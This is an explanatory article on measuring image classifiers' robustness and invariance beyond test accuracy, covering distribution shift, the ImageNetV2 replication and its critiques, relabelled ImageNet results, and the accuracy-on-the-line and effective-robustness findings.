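# Measuring the robustness and invariance of image classifiers beyond test-set accuracy

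## What do robustness, invariance and test accuracy mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "chicken" or "dog". Developers train one by showing a neural network many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They usually judge the classifier by its test accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly in a set that comes from the same source as the training images but was not used in training.

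The images a classifier is given in use usually differ from its training images. The light changes, the camera is further away, or a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place. Robustness is how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps under such changes. Invariance is giving the same answer to the same object before and after the change. High test accuracy does not guarantee robustness or invariance.

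### From pixels to an answer

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a small example with three classes and a greyscale image of two by two pixels, or four numbers. For each class, the classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. This gives one score per class, called a logit. Deep networks put many layers of computation between the pixels and these scores, but the last step is much the same.

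Raw scores can be negative and do not add up to 1, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It takes the exponential of each score o and divides by the total:

probability of class j = exp(oⱼ) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

In the textbook's example, the scores for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to 13.09. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the top answer is "chicken".

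Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and accuracy depends only on which score is highest. Doubling all three scores doesn't change the answer, "chicken", but raises its probability from 0.69 to about 0.90. Two classifiers can therefore have the same test accuracy but assign very different probabilities.

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its top answer. The classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 are correct.

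### ImageNet and the held-out test

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and from the annual competition that its makers ran on part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers queried several image search engines for each class, in English and in translation, and then paid online workers to vote on whether each image showed the object. From 2012 the competition's classification data had 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Each image has a single label.

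The organisers did not release the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers used the 50,000 validation images instead. A published "ImageNet accuracy" therefore nearly always means accuracy on the validation images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), for example, still uses them as its test set and takes a new validation set from the training images.

Test accuracy is used to estimate how often a classifier will label new images correctly. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the reasoning behind this, which usually stays implicit. Suppose some distribution D generates pairs of an image x and its correct label y. Researchers want to know the probability that the classifier f errs on a new pair from D. Since D is unknown, they draw a finite test set from it and use the error rate on that set as an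 estimate. The estimate applies to future images only if those images also come from D.

Under that assumption, the sampling error in test accuracy is small. Each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so the standard deviation of the measured accuracy over n images is at most √(0.25/n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 images. The conventional 95% margin is two standard deviations, about one point either way, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* derives. Recht and colleagues put the margin at no more than two points even at 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the 95% margin is less than half a point.

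But the margin of error accounts only for chance in which images were sampled from D. Testing on another million photographs from D would shrink it almost to zero, but if D contains hardly any cartoons or photographs taken at night, we would still learn little about how the classifier handles them.

"The same source" is also a loose description. The ImageNet organisers collected the validation and test images together and split them at random, so those two sets share a source in the strict sense. The training images came from the existing ImageNet collection, which had been gathered by the same strategy. The class frequencies also differ slightly, with 732 to 1,300 images per class in the training set and an equal number for every class in the validation set. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, calls the boundary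 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images arbitrary, because every image outside the training set is new to the classifier. That seems right, and it is a good reason to describe how two sets of images differ instead of only calling one of them "out of distribution".

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between p(x, y), the distribution of images x and labels y that a classifier was trained on, and q(x, y), the distribution it is tested or used on. The same-source assumption is that p(x, y) = q(x, y). The standard classification groups shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which part stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a compact version of it.

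In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), while the relation between image and label stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them, where a cat is still labelled "cat". A perfect classifier would still label the cartoons correctly, but a real one has fitted its weights to the kinds of image it saw often in training and may do badly on others.

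Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, q(y) ≠ p(y), while the images within each class look the same as before. For example, a developer might train a classifier on 1,000 equally large classes and then deploy it where some classes are very common and others almost never appear. This alone can change the measured accuracy. A classifier that is right on 90% of cats and 50% of chickens scores 70% on an even mixture of the two, but 86% on a mixture that is 90% cats.

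Concept shift changes the relation between image and label, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies by region across the United States. The correct label for the same picture of a can therefore depends on the region, and the change can't be detected from the pixels.

No classifier can be robust to shifts in general. The same chapter imagines a world in which the images stay exactly as they were but all the labels "cat" and "dog" swap places. From unlabelled images alone, no method could tell that world from one where nothing had changed. Any claim of robustness thus rests on some assumption about what may change and what may not. (Images of objects from outside the list of classes pose a separate problem. The right response there is to decline to answer, and Spratling treats it as a task of its own.)

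### Nuisance factors and invariance

An image's label is assumed to stay the same when the background, object size or lighting changes. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "nuisance transformation" for a change to an image that does not alter its class. The property that changes is a nuisance factor. Spratling's list of these factors includes orientation, scale, viewpoint, background, clutter, lighting, blur and image resolution. A change in any of them is a covariate shift, as long as the object remains recognisable.

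Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the task. In Spratling's example of a phone with a smashed screen, the crack is irrelevant to a classifier that names objects, but it is what a classifier that looks for defects has to detect. It also depends on the size of the change, since a 6 is still a 6 when tilted slightly but becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

Let t be a label-preserving change, say "replace the background with a beach". A classifier f is invariant to t if, for every image x,

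f(t(x)) = f(x)

The equation has a weaker and a stronger reading, depending on what f returns. If f returns the top answer, invariance only requires that answer to stay the same. If f returns the full list of probabilities, every probability must stay the same. Zhou and colleagues and *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) both state this stronger condition. Suppose the beach changes the earlier probabilities from 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The top answer is still "chicken", so the classifier is invariant in the weaker sense but not the stronger one, and it is much closer to a mistake.

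Real classifiers satisfy the equation only to a degree. *Manitest* (2015) proposes measuring that degree by how far an image can be transformed before the classifier's label changes. The degree can also vary between classes within a single classifier. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on handwritten Japanese characters after applying a random nuisance change to every image: a rotation, a different background brightness, or thicker or thinner strokes. They made the classes very unequal, with 4,828 training images in the largest and 5 in the smallest. Then they applied further changes of the same type to held-out images and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The probabilities moved more for smaller classes, although the changes worked the same way on every character. Showing the network the rare classes more often reduced the problem but did not remove it. A network described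 as invariant to rotation may therefore be invariant only for its common classes.

### Robustness, and how it relates to invariance

Invariance is measured by comparing the predictions f(x) and f(t(x)) with each other, while robustness is measured by comparing each with the correct label y. Let A be the share of images for which f(x) = y, and let Aₜ, the shifted accuracy, be the share for which f(t(x)) = y. Robustness to t is how much of the accuracy A remains after the images are transformed, expressed as the difference between A and Aₜ or as their ratio.

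A robustness claim must therefore specify two things, which *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, labels "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Here the first is accuracy and the second is a named nuisance factor. Robustness is also relative, as *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) stresses, so comparing classifiers by robustness alone can mislead. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% when images are altered is less robust than one that falls from 70% to 68%, but it still classifies more of the altered images correctly. Usage also varies within the field. Spratling, for example, uses "robustness" and "generalisation" as synonyms, both meaning correct predictions.

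Neither invariance nor accuracy implies the other. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly invariant to every t, yet it is right only a third of the time on equal numbers of cats, chickens and dogs. It keeps that accuracy under any change of background, so it is also perfectly robust in the relative sense, though useless in practice. An accurate classifier can also lack invariance. Zhou and colleagues describe a training set in which every dog stands on grass. A classifier that learned to rely on the grass could score well on held-out photographs from the same source and then fail on a dog in a house.

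Perfect invariance guarantees that accuracy stays the same, at whatever level it was, but robustness doesn't guarantee invariance. Accuracy can change only on images where the answer changes, so if t alters 5% of the top answers, accuracy moves by at most 5 points. But suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and a new background turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, even though at least a fifth of the answers have changed.

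Among classifiers that people train in practice, these properties tend to go together. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were also more invariant to rotation and to the removal of colour, with linear correlations above 0.8. Their invariance score uses no labels and rewards both matching predictions and high confidence, so a classifier that always answered "dog" with full confidence would get a perfect score. The correlation describes the networks in their sample and doesn't guarantee that a classifier selected or trained for invariance alone would be accurate.

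### Natural and adversarial changes

Everything so far has treated t as something that happens without regard to the classifier: the sun sets, or the photographer steps back. An adversarial change is different, because someone chooses it to cause an error. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, gives the usual definition. The attacker looks for a small pixel-by-pixel alteration δ that makes the classifier's loss, its measure of error in training, as large as possible:

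maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the alteration small, often too small for a person to notice.

A test with natural changes estimates average accuracy over conditions that might well occur, while an adversarial test searches for the worst case within a limit, however unlikely that case is to arise by accident. A classifier that does well on one kind of test does not reliably do well on the other. Spratling cites several studies in which defences against adversarial attack did little to improve robustness to ordinary image corruption. Changes of background, size and lighting are natural changes, and from here on "robustness" without a qualifier means robustness to natural changes.

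Some test sets combine natural images with adversarial selection. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets that Deng and colleagues used, consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because the network ResNet-50 got them wrong. A low score on it therefore partly reflects how the photographs were chosen.

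## How reliable is a test-accuracy figure?

A test-accuracy figure can mislead even when nobody has deliberately changed the background, size or lighting in the images. The simplest check is to collect a second test set in the same way as the first and see whether classifiers score the same on it. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Every classifier they tried scored lower on the new images. Researchers have since disputed how much of that drop reflects a weakness in the classifiers.

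### The replication

CIFAR-10's images came from a much larger collection that files pictures under keywords. Recht and colleagues returned to that collection and matched CIFAR-10's mix of keywords within each class, since the most common keyword for "airplane" was "stealth bomber" rather than one for an ordinary passenger plane. One of them picked images using the instructions given to CIFAR-10's student labellers, and a second reviewed the choices. The new test set had 2,000 images.

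To build ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, the source of nearly all the original validation images, for pictures from the year or two after ImageNet's collection ended. This gave 208,145 candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original validation images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the old test set too. For each class, they picked ten new images with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. They checked all 10,000 images by hand before running any classifier on them.

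Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, scored 78.3% on the old images. The linear fit gives a prediction of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new images, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. With a slope of 1.11, two classifiers one point apart on the old images are on average 1.11 points apart on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

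Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of how accuracy could fall on a new test set without changing the classifiers' ranking, though they don't offer it as the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every classifier loses accuracy and the ranking stays the same. Classifiers that were right a little over half the time lose the most. This fits the measured drops, which were 11.0 points for an older method that started at 35.1%, 12.5 for the early deep network AlexNet at 56.5%, and 10.7 for the best classifier at 82.9%.

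### Overfitting to the test set

Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be their new counterparts. If A is a classifier's accuracy, the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The last bracket is the sampling gap, the usual margin of error. It is about one percentage point for 10,000 images, far too small to explain the ImageNet drop. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference in how the old and new images were collected.

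The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had used the same ImageNet validation images for years to choose between designs and settings, which favours classifiers that happen to suit those images. This is called adaptive overfitting. Suppose a researcher compares 100 classifiers that are all truly right 75% of the time and whose errors are independent. On 50,000 images, the highest score will be about half a point too high through luck alone. Thousands of comparisons by many research groups could in principle produce a larger error.

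Recht and colleagues reject adaptive overfitting as the main cause of the lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 because the improvements from earlier to later classifiers were larger on the new images than on the old ones. Adaptive overfitting should have the opposite effect, since later classifiers come from more rounds of tuning on the old images and their scores there should be the most inflated. A second experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers retrained the network ResNet-50 five times, each time holding back 50,000 training images for testing and training on the old validation images instead. The correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for about 92.6% of the held-back images, compared with 92.5% of the old validation images and 84.7% of ImageNetV2.

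Tuning on the test set may have done little harm because the classifiers people train resemble one another. On CIFAR-10, the networks shared many errors, which makes it less likely that one scored best by luck. But the slope of the line relating new test accuracy to original test accuracy can't rule out every form of overfitting, because an equal drop in every classifier's new accuracy would lower the line without changing its slope.

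Overlap between training and test images can also inflate a score. Recht and colleagues found that about 800 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images have near-copies in the training set, and most classifiers got almost all of these right. Leaving them out lowers a 93% score only to about 92.4%.

### How the images were chosen

The distribution gap remains, and a further experiment showed how large it can be. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only the rule for picking ten images per class. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original validation images.

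| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the image-selection rule moved average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet networks tested. The first row is puzzling because ImageNetV2 matched the old test set on selection frequency but was still much harder.

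*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this to noise in the workers' votes. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Suppose eight of ten workers select each of two images, an old validation image and a new Flickr candidate. The old image had already passed a similar vote when ImageNet was built, while the Flickr pool contained many poor pictures. The candidate is therefore more likely to owe its eight votes to luck, and new workers would on average select it less often. The paper compares this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

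They also calculate the size of the effect in a toy model. Each image gets n votes, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the unfiltered pool. A share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set then follows the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten votes, that share is 10/14, so the other 29% of the new test set would effectively be unfiltered.

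To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both test sets to new workers, with 40 workers per image. The old images now had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, compared with 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They then estimated how classifiers would have scored if the two sets had matched in selection frequency. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new votes cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes per image leave some noise, and correcting for it with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

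The correction also weakens the slope argument. Among the classifiers in their study, the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), so there is no longer good evidence that gains are larger on new images. A slope of 1 still means that gains carry over in full, which is hard to reconcile with overfitting that worsens from one classifier to the next. A constant loss from overfitting could still account for part of the remaining 3.6 points.

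### Images that show several classes

A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a coffee mug has only one official label, and a classifier that names another of the objects is marked wrong. If ImageNetV2 contains more photographs like this, accuracy will fall even though the classifiers recognise objects as well as before. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested this on 315 classifiers in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Under the usual scoring, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. When any valid label counted as correct, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point.

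After relabelling, 48% of ImageNetV2 images had several valid labels, compared with only 16% of the original ImageNet images. This comparison is unreliable because different teams relabelled the two sets using different procedures, and more generous labelling of the new set would by itself shrink the accuracy gap. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had the same people review both sets. Three of these reviewers judged every distinct answer that 72 classifiers gave on about 40,000 images. Anzaku and colleagues report that, in samples of 1,000 images from each set, this team found several valid labels for 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. When every valid label was accepted, all the classifiers were still 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

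I would give that result more weight than the near-disappearance of the gap, and a comparison with people supports this. Shankar and colleagues also trained five people, all members of the research team, to label ImageNet images. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one point, while ResNet-50's accuracy was 8.4 points lower on the new set. The new images may be less typical of their classes, but a careful person can still recognise them.

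Neither correction removes the whole drop. The two corrections may also overlap, since workers may be less likely to select a cluttered picture, so it would be wrong to subtract both from the original 11.7 points.

### Relabelling the old test set

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, released new labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images under the name ReImageNet. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Of the affected images, 4,150 have a wrong label although a valid one exists, and the other 1,886 (3.8% of all images) show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that 33.3% of all images have several valid labels.

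None of the seven annotators was a specialist in the animals and plants that make up much of ImageNet, but the researchers trained them and answered their questions throughout. Each annotator took a group of related classes, studied the images, and wrote a working definition of each class before labelling anything. They then drew a box around each object and named it. An object detector suggested boxes, and OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, suggested 20 possible classes. The annotators could ignore any of these suggestions.

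The team first tried to label every object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. Some corrections required research. The team traced a photograph of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder, a similar-looking American species. A second round of checking, with suggestions from multimodal language models, was still under way when the paper appeared.

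The new scoring rule is permissive. Let pᵢ be the classifier's top answer for image i, and let Lᵢ* be the set of valid labels for that image, including equivalent classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Then

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ [pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ*]

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise, and N is the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. For a photograph of a barbershop that also shows a television and a wall clock, any of the three answers now earns the point. Scores under this rule are not comparable with a decade of published ImageNet results, so Volkov and colleagues also computed accuracy with the old labels on the same 48,114 images.

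| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP2 | Image–text matching model | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
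| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words, gained 5 to 6 points. The supervised classifiers, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels, gained 0.05 to 1.2 points. The language models gained more partly because they started with more errors that could be corrected. Volkov and colleagues' explanation is that models which depend less on supervised training are more sensitive to the quality of the test labels.

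EVA-02 gave a valid answer on about 1,400 of the 4,150 images whose old label was wrong. The old labels had counted all of those answers as errors, yet correcting the labels raised its total by only about 24 images. It must therefore have lost credit on nearly 1,400 other images, which can happen only where a classifier had matched a wrong old label. So EVA-02 reproduced the wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150 images, which would be almost impossible by chance with 1,000 classes. This is probably because the training images contain the same kinds of mistake. A supervised classifier can learn which wrong label an object tends to have in ImageNet, and the old test counted that label as correct.

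The new labels may be biased in the other direction, because multimodal language models supplied suggestions in the second round. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions can sway annotators, and this could account for some of the language models' gain.

### What a lead of one point means

One percentage point of accuracy on the validation set is 500 images. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 8% of the images, the 95% margin on the difference in their accuracy is only about a quarter of a point. A one-point lead is therefore unlikely to be due to which images were sampled. But the original labels are wrong on about 6,000 images, twelve times as many as a one-point lead represents.

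For classifiers trained in similar ways, the ranking is still informative. Shankar and colleagues found that, across their 72 classifiers, ordinary accuracy was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy when any valid label counts as correct. The size of a lead is less dependable. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set and found that recent classifiers had improved substantially less on the new labels than on the old. EVA-02's lead over EffNet-L2 shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9 on ReImageNet. Very small leads can vanish on new photographs. In the ImageNet replication, the classifiers that ranked first and fourth were 0.4 points apart on the old images, but both scored 72.2% on ImageNetV2.

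A one-point lead is much weaker evidence that one model is better when the two models learned from different kinds of data, because only one of them may have learned the patterns in ImageNet's labelling. For example, EffNetV2 beats SigLIP2 by 1.25 points on the old labels but trails it by 0.2 points on the new ones.

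## Are more accurate classifiers also more robust?

Classifiers with higher test accuracy usually also have higher accuracy on shifted data, as they did on ImageNetV2. Test accuracy is therefore a useful guide to robustness when the shift is mild and the classifiers were trained on similar data. It can be badly misleading when classifiers rely on a spurious cue, such as a background that usually appears with the label, and that cue stops being reliable. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice.

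### Accuracy on the line

The broadest evidence in favour of test accuracy comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on held-out images against its accuracy on shifted images. The models ranged from deep networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by the training images most like it.

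Percentages stop at 100, so a straight line can't fit them well over a wide range. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The fitted trend has the form

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

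Suppose a = 0.7 and b = 0. Classifiers with 60%, 90% and 99% test accuracy would then score 57%, 82% and 95% on the shifted images. Shifted accuracy rises with test accuracy, but the 90% classifier loses the most, about 8 points, so it is less robust than the 60% classifier.

The line fit the data very closely for most of the shifts tested. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

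| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
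| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line, even when it was trained on as few as 1% of the images.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why a line might appear. There are two classes, and each image is a point in d dimensions. The points of one class scatter evenly around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights θ, and answers according to its sign. Its accuracy then satisfies

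Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

Now let the shift multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and also move the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero and every classifier falls near a line of slope α/γ. The argument requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift changes a feature that some of them rely on, the last term can be large and will differ between classifiers.

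Some of the shifts that Miller and colleagues tested broke the pattern. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that classifiers sort into tumour and normal, the shifted images came from a hospital not in the training data and differed mainly in how laboratories stained and scanned the slides. Models with 95% test accuracy scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on the new hospital's images. Adding independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93, as they had expected from their theoretical model.

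### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy mostly follows test accuracy, a new training method can raise it just by producing a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two effects. Let acc₁ be a classifier's test accuracy, acc₂ its shifted accuracy, and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the trend across ordinary classifiers predicts for test accuracy x. (This β is a function, unrelated to the distance above.) The effective robustness of a classifier f is

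ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on shifted images, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the trend predicts shifted accuracies of 69% for the first and 81% for the second, their effective robustness (ρ) is +6 and −5 points. The second still gets slightly more of the shifted images right, so ρ alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

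For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when developers apply a method to an existing classifier. On a test that takes the worst result among nearly identical video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They kept more of their accuracy from frame to frame, but their initial accuracy was so much lower that ordinary classifiers still did better on the worst frames.

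The study covered 204 ImageNet models, including 78 ordinary classifiers used to define the trend and 86 models that used some method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or training on artificially altered images. Most of these methods brought little or no effective robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. Across the models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness on artificially corrupted images correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

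Training on much more data was the main exception, and the gains were small and uneven. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the trend, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million images, scored 0.23 points below it. The gains were far larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness there, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7. A classifier's ρ on one shift may therefore not carry over to another.

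### Image–text models

Models such as CLIP learn from images paired with captions. They can classify a photograph without training on the task's own images, by comparing it with a written description of each class. When Miller and colleagues applied two CLIP models to CIFAR-10 this way, both were slightly above the usual trend. Captions are unlikely to be the whole reason, because ordinary ImageNet classifiers applied directly to CIFAR-10's classes were even further above it. ImageNet classifiers fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10 followed the usual trend.

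Part of an ordinary classifier's drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from learning patterns specific to its training source. A model that wasn't trained on that source can't have learned those patterns from it. Broad pretraining may also include images like the shifted ones, in which case the shift isn't new to the model.

Later work suggests that the captions do matter in a narrower way. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) tests whether pretrained models succeed on new kinds of image because the pretraining set contained similar images, or because pretraining had already placed the image close to its class name in the model's internal representation, a property called alignment. Alignment predicted success better. Existing methods sometimes beat a model trained on the target images themselves when the images were well aligned, but all the methods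 did badly on poorly aligned images. Pretraining thus appears to give little protection on images outside what it covered.

Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for these models. The ImageNet test set does not come from CLIP's training source, so CLIP's score on it isn't in-distribution accuracy in the usual sense. Supervised classifiers also gain ImageNet accuracy by reproducing the dataset's labelling mistakes, which raises the accuracy that the trend predicts for them under distribution shift. Image–text models gain less this way, so some of their apparent robustness may arise because their ImageNet scores understate their accuracy.

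### Datasets without a line

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 may be unusually regular. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used a much wider range of images in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, based on nine designs pretrained on ImageNet, on collections of sketches, photographs, tissue slides and other material. They then tested each network on a different collection with the same classes, which gave 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets.

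Plotting accuracy on the shifted images against test accuracy gave a rising line for only some pairs of datasets, such as training on clip art and testing on sketches. For other pairs, such as training on infographics and testing on quick line drawings, every network did very badly on the shifted images, whatever its test accuracy. The two accuracies showed no clear relationship when networks were trained on images from one wildlife camera and tested on images from another. Networks trained on sketches had very different accuracies on photographs even when their test accuracies were nearly equal.

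This last pattern is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, which means that the training and test images do not determine which of several rules a classifier should learn. One network may recognise a horse by its outline and another by the texture of the shading. On sketches, both may be right almost every time, so the ordinary test does not distinguish them. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that the test was simply too easy to separate strong networks from weak ones, because the same networks should then have done best on every pair, and the order instead looked largely random.

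Even so, test accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy on shifted data among the measures Wenzel and colleagues took on images from the training source. Accuracy on another shifted dataset from the same task was a better predictor still. They never found that higher test accuracy systematically went with lower shifted accuracy, and they advise developers to concentrate on improving test accuracy.

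However, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several real-world datasets on which accuracy on shifted data falls as test-set accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce this pattern, and proves a lower bound on shifted error for a linear classifier. A classifier that memorises mislabelled training images has to use some feature to single them out. Relying on that feature may do little harm on images from the same source but cause errors when the feature changes.

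### A cue that reverses

The same classifiers can produce either a rising or a falling line. For example, suppose that 95% of cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand. One classifier uses only the animal and is right 80% of the time on any background. Another uses only the background and labels grass "cow" and sand "camel". On a test set with the usual mix, the background-only classifier scores 95%, 15 points higher than the animal-only classifier. If the association reverses, so that 95% of cows stand on sand and 95% of camels on grass, the background-only classifier scores 5% and the animal-only classifier still scores 80%.

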